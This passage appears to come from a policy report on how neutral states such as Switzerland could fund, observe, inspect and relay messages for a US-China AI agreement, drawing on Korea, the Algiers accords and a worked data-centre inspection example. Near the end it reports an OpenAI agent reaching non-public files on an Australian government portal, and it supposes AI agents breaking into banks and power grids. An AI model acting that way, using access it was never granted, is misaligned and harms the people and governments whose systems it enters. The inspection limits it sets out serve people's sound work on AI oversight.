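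The best protection is probably to collect the money before the work begins. The nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan had about $150 million in pledges before it bought any fuel. An AI inspectorate could ask a neutral donor for five years' support in advance and keep a year's salaries in reserve. It should also disclose every gift and give donors no role in choosing sites or staff. However, a donor that pays in advance can no longer withhold the money if the agreement turns into something it dislikes.

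### What a neutral state could safely pay for

The risk to neutrality depends on what the money does to the parties' rivalry more than on the amount. The uses below run from the least risky to the most:

| Use of the money | Why a rival might object | Terms that would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meetings | It has little reason to, if its own delegates are in the room | A published formula for each state's share |
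| Research on verification | The results may suit one side's chips, or have military uses | Open publication, with researchers from both sides |
| Inspection | A finding can lead to sanctions against it | Payment into the general budget, with no say over sites or staff |
| Help for poorer states | The donor seems to be buying members for a treaty it won't join | The same offer to every poor state, whether or not it joins |
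| Coercion of violators | The donor is helping to punish it | None that would be enough |

Help for poorer states ranks above inspection because it may use the neutral state's wealth to extend the agreement. Inspectors serve all the parties, including the one they are checking. But if a neutral state pays a third country to give up its chips, a great power that opposes the agreement will see the neutral state as an opponent.

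Aid that doesn't depend on joining the agreement is safer. Switzerland already supports the International Computation and AI Network, which aims to open AI research and computing to more countries, according to Digital Watch. Help for people who have been harmed is also easier to defend. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the parties to the nuclear ban treaty are planning a trust fund for health studies in communities affected by nuclear weapons, and later for humanitarian aid. If they accept money from outsiders, it would be hard to call a Swiss gift hostile.

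Earmarking protects a neutral donor less than it seems to. Suppose a treaty body spends $10 million on meetings and $10 million on enforcing sanctions, and a neutral state offers $10 million for meetings only. The body can then move its own $10 million from meetings to enforcement, which doubles the enforcement budget even though none of the gift is spent on it. The parties could prevent this by keeping enforcement in a separate account that only they may fund, at a level they set before the gift arrives.

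### State aid and private loans

In peacetime the law of neutrality allows all of this. If two parties go to war with each other, the source of the money matters. The Hague ban on government supplies of war material doesn't mention cash, but on the traditional view customary law also forbids a neutral government from giving or lending a belligerent money for its war, even if it makes the same offer to both sides.

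Private lenders are much freer. Article 18 of Hague V generally lets them lend to one side without losing their neutral status, and their government has no general duty to stop them. In October 1915, while the United States was neutral, J.P. Morgan arranged a loan of $500 million for Britain and France. By 1917 American investors had lent the Allies more than $2 billion and Germany only a small fraction of that. The loans were lawful, but they gave Germany good reason to doubt that America was impartial.

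The two categories can be hard to tell apart when a government backs private trade. During the Second World War, the Swiss government advanced money to Swiss exporters so that Germany could buy from them on credit. By the end of the war, Germany owed more than a billion francs. A commission of experts that reported in 2002 regarded state credit for war material as a breach of neutrality.

If the United States and China were at war, a neutral government could probably still lawfully pay its share of the inspectorate's budget, as long as the inspectorate served both sides and neither could draw on the money. Paying for new security equipment at an American data centre would be much riskier, even if the agreement required the equipment, because the same data centre may be working for the American armed forces. A bank in Zurich could lend the American company the money instead, unless Swiss law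 forbade it. The Swiss government should not guarantee that loan, because Swiss taxpayers would then be covering a belligerent's debts.

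## Observing meetings and inspecting compliance

Diplomats use the word "observer" for two different jobs. An observer state sends delegates to a treaty's meetings, where they listen and may speak but don't check compliance. In third-party inspection, people from a state outside the treaty visit the parties' sites to check whether the parties are keeping their promises. Dozens of governments observe meetings every year, but neutral states rarely carry out inspections. The best-known attempt, in Korea, lasted less than three years.

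### What observer states may do

The nuclear ban treaty has typical rules for observers. The United Nations' *Provisional rules of procedure of the Meeting of States Parties* (2022) allows any state that has not joined to take part as an observer. Its delegates can follow the proceedings, make statements and submit papers, according to ICAN, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. They cannot vote, and their government must pay a share of the meeting's costs. Human Rights Now's *Summarized Report First Meeting of States Parties on the TPNW* (2022) recorded 34 observer states and 49 parties at the first meeting, in Vienna in June 2022, so observers made up about 40% of the governments present.

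Article 8 of the treaty requires the parties to invite non-members, so they can't easily keep out one they dislike. The parties to an AI agreement might want more control over who attends, because they would sometimes discuss which data centres looked suspicious and where the monitoring was weak. They could open the annual conference to every state and close the sessions that deal with particular sites.

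Having no vote is partly an advantage for a neutral state. If the parties had to decide whether China had broken the agreement, an observer would not have to vote either way.

### Switzerland and the nuclear ban treaty

Switzerland voted to adopt the treaty in 2017, but in 2024 its government confirmed its earlier decisions not to join. The FDFA's *Update on the report of the working group* (2024) explains the decision. Humanitarian concerns and international law favoured joining. The arguments against were that no nuclear-armed state had joined, so the treaty would do little to reduce arsenals, and that membership would send mixed signals to NATO countries when Switzerland wanted to work more closely with them after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The working group found that neutrality itself "speaks neither for nor against joining".

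The Swiss government (2024) gave a different reason for attending, saying that its observer status lets it serve as a bridge between the ban treaty and the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the five recognised nuclear powers accept. The FDFA's *Switzerland's position on the nuclear weapons ban treaty* (2022) had raised the concern that the new treaty might complicate the work of the old one, and attending was a way for Switzerland to find out whether it did.

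Switzerland was pressed both to stay out of the nuclear ban treaty and to join it. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Switzerland* cites a report in the newspaper *Le Temps* that NATO's secretary-general, Jens Stoltenberg, met the Swiss defence minister in 2023 to argue against joining. The Monitor calls on Switzerland to join urgently and notes that Swiss policy already complies with every prohibition in the treaty. ICAN welcomes observers but calls observing "not a substitute for joining". The Swiss parliament has repeatedly urged the government to sign. The left supports the treaty on pacifist grounds, while SwissCommunity reports that members of the right-wing Swiss People's Party support it because of the constraints it would put on Switzerland, presumably in its dealings with NATO.

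Campaigners have since collected 105,674 signatures to force a popular vote on joining. In April 2026 the government recommended rejecting the proposal, calling membership "a purely symbolic act", according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Initiative* (2026). It added that Switzerland still attends the meetings as an observer.

The working group acknowledged a weak point in the Swiss case for staying out. Austria and Ireland both joined the treaty while taking part in NATO's partnership programme, and their cooperation with NATO does not seem to have suffered. There is also little sign that Switzerland achieved much as a bridge-builder. The working group's main example is that Switzerland was able to express support for a constructive relationship between the two treaties. The feared clash between them had not happened, but the working group attributed this largely to the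 conduct of the ban treaty's own members.

Sweden and Finland observed the 2022 meeting but not the next one, in November 2023. By then Finland had joined NATO and Sweden was waiting to join. An observer can stop attending whenever it chooses, so the parties to an AI agreement shouldn't rely on one for anything they need every year.

The parties might also ask why an observer state has not joined the treaty. If the observer has a large computing cluster, as Switzerland does, they could reasonably ask it to declare its chips before they let it into sessions on inspection methods.

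### Neutral inspectors in Korea

The armistice that stopped the Korean War on 27 July 1953 created the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission. Both sides had promised not to use the pause to build up their forces. *The Korean War Armistice Agreement* (1953) let soldiers enter Korea only to replace others who were leaving, up to 35,000 a month for each side, and let each side replace worn-out weapons one for one with the same type. All of this traffic had to go through ten ports of entry, five in the North and five in the South, where the neutral inspectors would watch it.

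The armistice defined neutral nations as those "whose combatant forces have not participated in the hostilities in Korea", so a country could qualify even if it was allied with one side or sympathized with it. The United Nations Command, the American-led force that had fought for the South, nominated Sweden and Switzerland. North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia, both in the Soviet bloc. During the talks, North Korea and China had also proposed the Soviet Union, and the UN Command had proposed Norway, but both sides dropped these proposals. The Soviet Union would not have met the definition, because its pilots were secretly flying fighters over North Korea. Sweden was running a hospital in Pusan for the UN side, but it still qualified because the medical staff weren't combatants.

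Each of the four states appointed one senior officer to the commission, which was supposed to meet every day near Panmunjom, on the line between the two armies. The commission directed 20 inspection teams of at least four officers, half of them from each pair of states. Ten teams lived at the ports, and the other ten waited near the headquarters to investigate reported violations elsewhere. Neither side could send out more than five of these at once. The teams could inspect weapons closely enough to tell whether they were reinforcements but had no right to examine secret designs.

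The armistice left plenty of room for obstruction:

- Two of the four members came from each side's list and nobody had a casting vote, so any disputed question could end in a tie.
- A team had to report as a whole. An officer who disagreed could write a separate report, but it counted as "information only".
- The Military Armistice Commission, where the two armies handled violations, could not take final action on a team's report until the neutral commission had evaluated it.
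- Each side supplied the drivers, interpreters and communications staff for inspections on its own territory.

Problems began almost at once. The UN Command declared a great deal of traffic for the teams at the southern ports to count, while the northern authorities declared very little and controlled what the teams there saw. Some crossings on the border with China had no team. The UN Command accused the North of bringing in hundreds of combat aircraft, but the Polish and Czechoslovak members blocked or delayed mobile inspections. Swiss and Swedish officers complained that they were inspecting one side much more thoroughly than the other.

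The South obstructed the inspectors too. Syngman Rhee's government had never wanted the armistice and accused the Polish and Czechoslovak officers of spying. In August 1955 crowds tried to force their way into the teams' compounds while American soldiers held them back. Switzerland and Sweden had been pressing to abolish or shrink the commission, and that year the parties agreed to cut the number of teams.

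On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced that it was suspending inspections in the South, citing the North's violations and the conduct of the Polish and Czechoslovak members. The teams left the southern ports on 9 June, and those in the North withdrew soon afterwards. The complaints had some basis, but the UN Command didn't stress its other motive, which was that American commanders wanted to bring in newer weapons that the one-for-one rule prohibited. In June 1957 the UN Command renounced that rule, and by early 1958 the United States had nuclear-capable artillery and rockets in South Korea.

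The commission itself stayed at Panmunjom, with much less to do. North Korea forced out the Czech delegation in 1993 and the Polish one in 1995. Swedish and Swiss officers are still there, and their work includes observing the UN Command's investigations of alleged armistice breaches. Sweden joined NATO in 2024, but the armistice's 1953 definition of a neutral nation does not rule out allies.

Much of the trouble came from how the commission was appointed. Each side picked the neutrals it trusted, so the commission divided along the same lines as the conflict it was meant to supervise. If Washington and Beijing each nominated two friendly states to inspect data centres, they could expect the same tied votes. It would be safer to use only states that both accept, even if that leaves just one or two, and to make every inspector's findings count. Better rules probably wouldn't have kept the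 Korean inspections going for long, though, since by 1956 the stronger army on each side of the line wanted something the inspectors were there to prevent.

### The six-state offer of 1986

In August 1986, at Ixtapa in Mexico, the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania made a detailed offer to help monitor a halt to American and Soviet nuclear tests. Neither superpower had asked for their help. Experts from the six countries would work with American and Soviet colleagues to set up temporary seismic stations at the test sites. They would also place observers at existing stations elsewhere in the two countries and inspect large chemical explosions, which can look like small nuclear tests on a seismograph.

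The six were an odd group of outsiders. Greece belonged to NATO, and India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only Sweden had both a policy of neutrality and long experience in detecting nuclear tests from a distance.

The Soviet Union had stopped testing a year earlier and welcomed the offer. The Reagan administration turned it down. It said the United States had to test as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security. It also wanted better checks on existing test limits before discussing a ban. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, and the six states never got their stations.

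Yet in July 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, began recording with instruments near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, under an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. So access was possible, at least on the Soviet side. The six states had offered to verify the test halt, but the United States also objected to the halt itself. A neutral state that offers inspectors for an AI agreement could be equally well prepared and still be refused by a government that wants to keep training AI models.

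### What the treaty record shows about inspectors

Korea and the six-state offer are only two cases. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They sorted inspectors into three types: the parties' own people, staff of a new organisation that the treaty creates, and staff of an existing organisation.

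Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time and institutional inspectors 4.9% of the time. Multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors 47.4% of the time. If each of the 99 mechanisms is either bilateral or multilateral, these percentages can only correspond to 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones. The multilateral figure would then depend on 18 mechanisms, some of which probably belong to the same treaty, since treaties average three mechanisms each.

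Two rivals can inspect each other, and each may prefer to trust its own inspectors. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Mutual inspection is very hard to organise among a hundred members. A central secretariat solves that problem, and governments find it harder to dismiss the secretariat's conclusions as politically motivated.

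The categories cannot show how well inspectors from neutral states perform, because none of them separates these inspectors from others. A Swiss engineer employed by a treaty body, for example, counts as institutional. The data also exclude the Korean commission, because the armistice was signed six years before the period begins. The percentages measure how often negotiators chose each type of inspector, not how often the inspectors caught violations.

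Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a multilateral AI treaty needs its own inspectorate, which would rely first on continuous monitoring and use visits as a backstop. A neutral state could supply some of the staff. Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat, ran the International Atomic Energy Agency from 1981 to 1997, when Sweden was still outside any alliance, but he answered to the agency. If a neutral government sent a team under its own flag, the treaty would have to define what the team could do, as the Korean armistice did for its neutral inspection teams.

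### What an outsider could check in a data centre

The armistice let inspectors count weapons but not see secret designs. A similar limit would suit AI, because many useful checks reveal little about how a company builds its models.

| Task | What the inspector learns | Suitable for a neutral team? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting chips and servers | How much equipment is there | Yes |
| Checking seals and cameras | Whether anyone has moved or opened equipment | Yes |
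| Reading power meters | Roughly how hard the chips are working | Yes, if the readings are averages over several minutes |
| Checking the cables between groups of chips | How much data can pass between them | Probably |
| Watching the parties' inspectors | Whether both sides follow the agreed procedure | Yes |
| Reading training code or data | How the company trains its models | No |
| Handling model weights | The finished model itself | No |
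| Examining chip designs in detail | How to copy the chips, or attack them | No |

Rivals would also be reluctant to show each other code or weights, and a shared data centre with encrypted files is one way to address this. But the United States and China would be inspecting each other, so either could expect retaliation in kind if it stole secrets. A neutral state with no frontier laboratory has no comparable secrets to lose. Its security service may also be weaker than theirs, so secrets could leak even if it tried to protect them.

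Counting chips is the simplest task, and it could start immediately. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and set up security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. These measures do not show what the chips are being used for.

Inspectors can learn a little more from cables. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can flow in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The link would be fast enough to carry a chatbot's text but too slow for the group to join others in a large training run. Inspectors could confirm the limit by looking at the hardware, without seeing any code. But the limit would not be enough to enforce the 2025 draft treaty. Sixteen H100s need about two years to reach the 10^24 FLOP at which the draft's ban applies, so a single group of 128 could reach it in about three months.

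Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably tell what work a chip was doing from its power use alone if a government were trying to deceive them. Baker and colleagues propose a more modest use of power readings, in which a company declares what its chips did and inspectors check whether the declared work accounts for the computing inferred from those readings.

### An inspection with a neutral team present

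A hypothetical American data centre has 2,048 H100 chips, eight in each of its 256 servers. The company has declared that, for the past 30 days, 192 servers were answering customers' questions and the other 64 were switched off. Chinese inspectors arrive to check the declaration, as the treaty allows, and four inspectors from a neutral state come with them under a separate agreement.

1. At the gate, the neutral team notes when the guards let the Chinese inspectors in and confirms that they are carrying only the agreed equipment.
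2. Both teams count the servers. The neutral team compares the numbers on the seals with its list from the last visit. There are 256 servers and the seals are intact.
3. The neutral team reads a sealed meter that covers the servers but not the cooling. A server of this kind draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, so 192 of them should average no more than 1.92 megawatts. The meter shows an average of 2.56.
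4. The difference, 0.64 megawatts, is what the other 64 servers would draw if they had been running at full load all month. Servers that someone had left on but idle would explain only part of it.

Those 64 servers hold 512 chips. At half of their full speed in FP8, each performs about 10^15 operations a second, and 30 days is about 2.6 million seconds:

512 × 10^15 × 2.6 million ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP

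That is enough to cross the threshold for the draft's outright ban, so the discrepancy is serious, but it doesn't prove that anyone trained a model. The meter may be faulty, or the company may have moved customers' work to those servers without recording it. Somebody now has to check what the 64 servers ran. The neutral team seals the servers, which ends its part in the technical work. The company then sends its encrypted records to the shared data centre, or the Chinese inspectors examine them on site under whatever safeguards the treaty provides.

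The neutral team would report the count, the condition of the seals, the meter reading and any delay at the gate, but not whether the United States had broken the treaty. The report would still be useful to both sides. It would be harder for Washington to claim that the Chinese inspectors had invented the meter reading, and the company would have a witness if the inspectors photographed something they shouldn't have.

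The Korean experience suggests some terms for the team's mandate. The team should have its own interpreters, test equipment and transport. Each member should be able to file a report that carries full weight. As under the 1953 rule, the team should send its original reports without waiting for translation or evaluation. Both governments should receive them on the same day.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that formal challenge inspections tend to go unused when the suspected state has a great power behind it, because nobody wants to make the accusation. They propose that an unusual meter reading trigger a visit automatically. A neutral state could then send inspectors without having to accuse anyone.

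None of this would find an undeclared data centre. Governments look for hidden sites with satellites, intercepted communications and informers, and most neutral states have far less of this capacity than the United States or China. In the Uppsala data, all ten clauses that protect such national surveillance from interference are in bilateral treaties. A neutral team would therefore depend on tips from the two rivals, as the mobile teams in Korea did, and either rival might use a tip to get a look inside a compliant site.

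## Carrying messages between rivals

Suppose inspectors find that an American data centre has used far more power than its operator declared. The Chinese government will want an explanation within hours, and by then it may not be on speaking terms with Washington. A state that is in touch with both can carry the question over and bring the answer back. This is the simplest form of good offices, and other forms ask more of the third state:

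| Role | What the third state does | Who has to agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relay | Passes on messages without changing them | Both rivals, and either can stop listening at any time |
| Protecting power | Looks after one state's interests and citizens in another when the two have no diplomatic relations | The state it represents, the state where it does the work, and itself |
| Mediator | Suggests terms of its own | Both rivals, though neither has to accept the terms |
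| Guarantor | Makes sure that each side performs, or makes cheating unprofitable | Both rivals and the guarantor, in writing |

Articles 45 and 46 of the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations set the rules for protecting powers and require that the receiving state find the protecting power acceptable. The United States and China have embassies in each other's capitals, so they would need protecting powers only if a crisis closed those embassies.

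Guarantees vary most in what they demand of the guarantor. In 1839 five great powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality, and Britain gave Germany's breach of it as a reason for going to war in 1914. A permanently neutral state cannot make a promise that could require it to go to war, but it can make a smaller one, to hold something valuable from one side and release it only once the other side has done what it agreed to do.

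### The Swiss relay in Tehran

The United States broke off relations with Iran in April 1980, and Switzerland has represented American interests in Tehran since that May. Most of the work is consular, such as handling passports for American citizens and trying to visit those in prison, but Swiss diplomats also carry messages between the two governments.

On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, Iran's best-known general. The Wall Street Journal reported that within hours the US government had warned Iran not to escalate, in a message sent to an encrypted fax machine at the Swiss embassy. The Swiss ambassador delivered it to Iran's foreign minister, who was furious, but the two governments went on exchanging messages for several days. On 8 January Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and then both sides stopped. It is hard to say how much the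 Swiss contributed, since neither government wanted a war and Iran's foreign minister also announced on Twitter that the retaliation was over. But the Swiss channel let the two governments speak frankly without having to posture in public.

Rivals don't need to trust a relay much to use it. Iran kept accepting messages from the Swiss even after it had bought rigged cipher machines from the Swiss company Crypto AG and jailed one of its salesmen. Eavesdropping by the relay matters less when the sender wants the other side to read the message anyway. The relay could still change the wording, but a digital signature would expose that, because it stops matching if anyone alters the text.

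The people who carry the messages are more vulnerable. In June 2025 Switzerland temporarily closed its embassy in Tehran because of the war between Israel and Iran. It kept the mandate, but its diplomats had to work from outside the country just when the United States and Iran most needed a channel.

### Algeria and the hostages

Algeria did far more than Switzerland, and did it in about ten weeks. Iranian militants had seized the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979, and ten days later President Jimmy Carter froze Iran's assets. A year later, Iran still held 52 hostages and the United States still held the assets. Neither government would go first in handing over what it held, and Iranian officials refused to meet American officials.

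Iran chose Algeria as the go-between in the hostage crisis, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Envoys to present hostage terms* (November 1980). The State Department still insisted then that Algeria was an intermediary, "not mediator or adviser". The Algerian team consisted of the ambassadors in Tehran and Washington, the head of the central bank, and the foreign minister as chief negotiator. They carried each side's terms to the other, which the White House Historical Association says slowed the negotiations. At Christmas Iran demanded a deposit of $24 billion. Mark Feldman, an American who took part, recalls in an oral history published by an association of former diplomats (ADST, 2022) that Carter decided to ignore impossible demands and invited the Algerians to Washington.

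By then the Algerians were doing more than carrying messages. *40 Years Later* (Chikhaoui, 2021) credits them with the idea that the two governments need not sign a treaty with each other. Algeria would instead issue a declaration listing what each had promised, and each would notify Algeria that it accepted. Time's *Hostage Breakthrough* reported that none of Iran's factions wanted to be known at home for compromising with the United States. It therefore helped that they could present the deal as one with Algeria. American and Iranian representatives signed separately on 19 January 1981, according to the Stimson Center.

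The exchange itself went through Algerian hands. The declaration's text, which is in Overheid.nl's *Notawisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Regering* (1981), a Dutch government publication, sets out the order:

1. The United States moves Iranian gold, deposits and securities to a central bank that both sides accept. They chose the Bank of England.
2. The Bank of England holds everything in an account in the name of Algeria's central bank, so neither rival can withdraw it.
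3. The hostages leave Iran.
4. The Algerian government certifies to its central bank that all 52 have safely departed.
5. Algeria's central bank tells the Bank of England to release the money.

Until the fourth step, either side could withdraw on 72 hours' notice. If the United States gave notice but the hostages left Iran within those 72 hours, the money still went to Iran. If they did not leave in time, or if Iran withdrew, the money went back to the United States. These terms kept either side from ending up with both the hostages and the money.

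The account held almost $8 billion. In *United States-Iran Agreement on Release of the American Hostages*, Carter (1981) told Congress that Iran would use $3.67 billion of its assets to pay off loans from groups of banks and that another $1.418 billion would stay available for other bank debts. Iran would receive about $2.9 billion immediately. Carter planned to sign four further orders, including the one that lifted trade sanctions, only after the hostages were released.

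On the morning of 20 January the money was in place. Time's *Iran Hostages* reports that Algerian doctors had examined the hostages and that two Air Algérie jets had clearance to leave Tehran. The jets waited for hours and took off only after Carter's term had ended at noon in Washington. The arrangement gave Algeria no way to make them leave sooner.

Both governments had to trust Algeria's word on one fact, whether 52 people had left Iran, and anyone could check that when the plane landed in Algiers. Algeria never promised to enforce anything. The Bank of England did not have to be neutral, and Britain was an American ally. But the bank had protested loudly when the United States froze Iran's funds, and in Time's view Iran would trust it for that reason.

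An AI agreement could use the same device for a single exchange. Suppose China agrees to dismantle an undeclared cluster of 5,000 chips, and in return the United States agrees to release a shipment that its export rules have held up. The shipment goes to a neutral warehouse, and officials from the neutral state send it on once they have counted the dismantled chips. This would not work if China had promised to delete a model, since it could keep a copy. Algeria only had to certify one event, but a limit on training runs has to hold every day for years, so the device would be of little use there either.

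Switzerland and Qatar shared this kind of work in September 2023, when the United States and Iran each freed five prisoners. About $6 billion of Iranian oil money left South Korea and reportedly went to Switzerland's central bank for conversion, according to USIP's *Iran-US Prisoner Swap*. The money then moved to banks in Qatar, and Qatar told both governments when all of it had arrived, according to an unnamed source in DW's *US prisoners head home in swap as Iranians land in Tehran* (2023). The Swiss ambassador flew out with the freed Americans, according to Iran International.

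In 1981 Iran had received its own share at once, and the money left in escrow went to pay debts and claims against it. This time the third state kept the money and was supposed to release it gradually for food, medicine and similar purchases. Weeks later Hamas attacked Israel, and American and Qatari officials reportedly agreed that Iran could not draw on the money for the time being. A neutral state that holds something for years should expect one of the depositors to ask it to change the terms.

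### Who gets accepted

In 2022 Russia refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, despite Switzerland's long record in such work. Ukraine had broken off relations with Russia on the day of the invasion, and it asked Switzerland that summer to represent it. Switzerland agreed but also needed Russia's consent. Rejecting the request on 11 August, a spokesman for the Russian foreign ministry said that Switzerland had lost its neutral status by joining the Western sanctions and could not act as an intermediary or a representative.

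Russia was not entirely consistent, because it left in place the arrangements under which Switzerland had represented Russia in Georgia, and Georgia in Russia, since 2009. Those arrangements were useful to Russia, which had no embassy in Georgia, whereas a Swiss mandate for Ukraine would mainly have benefited Ukrainians. So the refusal was probably in part a punishment for the sanctions. A protecting power needs the consent of the government with the least to gain from its work, and a state that wants the role can lose it through a decision on another subject.

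None of the states that mediated between the United States and Iran in 2025 and 2026 was neutral in the legal sense. Oman carried messages between the delegations in the spring of 2025, until Israel attacked Iran two days before the sixth round of talks. Qatar helped arrange the ceasefire that June, a day after Iranian missiles struck the American air base on its territory. Oman mediated again in February 2026, but the United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of that month. Pakistan then brokered a ceasefire in April.

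All three have military ties to Washington. Oman gives American forces access to its bases, Qatar hosts the largest American base in the region, and the United States has designated Pakistan a major non-NATO ally. But they also had working relations with Tehran, and Pakistan has looked after Iran's interests in Washington since the early 1990s. Iran seems to have cared more about a mediator's access to the American president than about its distance from him. China might likewise prefer, say, Singapore or the United Arab Emirates to a stricter neutral.

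Attacks also ended Oman's talks twice in nine months, though Oman had done nothing obviously wrong either time. A mediator can improve the terms on offer, but it can't do much to stop a government that has decided to use force.

### The direct line between Washington and Beijing

The idea of an emergency channel for AI dates back to at least 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside and the Chinese side seemed serious about having one. According to the Los Angeles Times, the two governments revived the idea in May 2026 because both were alarmed by Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that is very good at breaking into computer systems. They announced the channel after Xi's visit to Washington that September.

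They published separate accounts, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes together. The two texts agree on the substance. The countries will hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of the technology and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The wording differs in two places:

- The White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese State Council calls it AI. The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed on the new term, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported.
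- The next exchange will take place "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

The difference over dates hardly matters. The difference over names could matter if anyone had to apply the text strictly, because superintelligence in the usual sense does not exist yet, and a line reserved for incidents involving it would have no messages to carry. Neither government appears to read the text that way. A more serious gap is that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, but each government decides for itself what counts as a threat. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, set a separate limit on the dialogue by insisting that it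 must not drift towards global governance.

Progress since then has been modest. In November Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said the channel was still being set up, and EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) also described it as under development on 12 November. A week later in Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety while Trump spoke against global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that new American restrictions on AI chips were straining relations at the same time.

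Even if the line is finished, the two governments might have little to send over it. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that AI companies in both countries don't currently give their governments the necessary information. No US federal law specifically requires these companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and the voluntary accord that six of them signed at the White House in September sets no deadline for reporting. The Chinese government has much more authority over its companies, but it divides AI supervision among several agencies and has no central body for AI safety.

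### What a relay could add

A neutral relay could be useful when one government refuses to be seen talking to the other. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A written message delivered by a Swiss or Singaporean diplomat might have worked better, since Beijing could have read it while still publicly refusing to talk. Iran did much the same for months in 1980, when it dealt with Washington only through Algeria. A relay would have made no difference, though, if Chinese officials hadn't wanted to know what the message contained.

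Someone has to prepare such a route before a crisis, with named contacts in both capitals, signing keys and regular tests. After the hotline opened in 1963, American and Soviet operators tested it every hour, even when their governments had nothing to say to each other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Their organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, has a project, CATALINK, to build a more resilient crisis communications system. A neutral state could test a backup line at almost no cost.

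The backup would be slower than the direct line, because going through an intermediary might add an hour or two. That delay is tolerable for a dispute about a power meter, but a warning that an AI agent was spreading through a country's electricity network might be worthless if it arrived two hours late.

A line between two countries also leaves out all the others. If a Chinese model broke into a hospital network in Brazil, nothing in the September texts would oblige Beijing or Washington to tell Brazil. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) sets a better example. It requires a state that has an accident likely to spread radiation across a border to notify the countries at risk, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. A neutral state could relay warnings about AI incidents as the agency does for nuclear accidents, at least until a treaty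 body existed. This would be especially useful to governments outside the agreement, which would have no seat in the treaty's meetings.

The neutral state might also propose a definition of an incident. That would be mediation, and the method from Algiers would suit it. The neutral state would publish the definition, and each government would notify the neutral state that it accepts, so neither government would have to adopt the other's text or settle whether to write "SI" or "AI". The definition could be simple, such as any case in which an AI system gains access to another country's computers without permission.

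The hardest service to supply is a finding about who caused an incident. If an AI agent attacked a Chinese bank from servers in Virginia, Beijing might suspect the American government, the American company might blame a thief who had stolen its model, and neither would believe the other's investigators. A neutral laboratory could compare the bank's records with the company's. The company would have to provide its logs and probably some access to the model, so the work might have to take place in something like the shared data centre. The investigation would also take weeks, ending long after a relay of messages had finished.

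Switzerland has seen such findings drawn into a dispute, even though the laboratory work appears to have been sound. Its government laboratory in Spiez analyses samples for the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. After someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, claimed to have confidential results from Spiez that pointed to a Western incapacitating agent called BZ. The OPCW replied that the substance was in a control sample, which it had added to test the laboratories. According to the Dutch authorities, the Russian officers caught outside the OPCW's headquarters that April had planned to go on to Spiez.

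### A delay that no relay would have shortened

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion.

Since OpenAI found out at some point in August, the delay breaks down as follows:

- From the intrusion to its discovery: between 44 and 74 days
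- From the discovery to telling the government: between 10 and 40 days
- Delivering the message, once OpenAI had decided to send it: presumably a few hours at most

A neutral relay could have improved only the last of these, and OpenAI did not need one to reach Australia, an American ally it could contact at any time. A relay in Bern or Singapore could not have passed on a warning before OpenAI knew it should give one, and it would not have made the company decide any faster once it knew.

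If the portal had belonged to the Chinese government, the message would probably have had to pass through Washington first. The American government could have used the direct line, a relay or its embassy in Beijing, but only after OpenAI had told it about the intrusion. A US law requiring companies to report an intrusion within 72 hours of discovering it would have saved between 7 and 37 days, but a foreign state cannot pass that law.

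Most of the delay came before the discovery, and an outsider can shorten that part only if it can detect the problem itself. In April 1986 the Soviet Union kept quiet about the Chernobyl disaster for almost three days. Instruments at a nuclear power station in neutral Sweden picked up the fallout, and Swedish diplomats asked Moscow what had happened. The Soviet government admitted the accident that evening. An AI agent that copies files from an Australian portal leaves traces in Australian and American computers, where a neutral state has no monitoring tools.

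## Whether support is compatible with neutrality

A neutral state that hosts an AI inspectorate, or lends it staff, will sooner or later have to explain why this is not taking sides. Its lawyers would probably rest the case on four premises:

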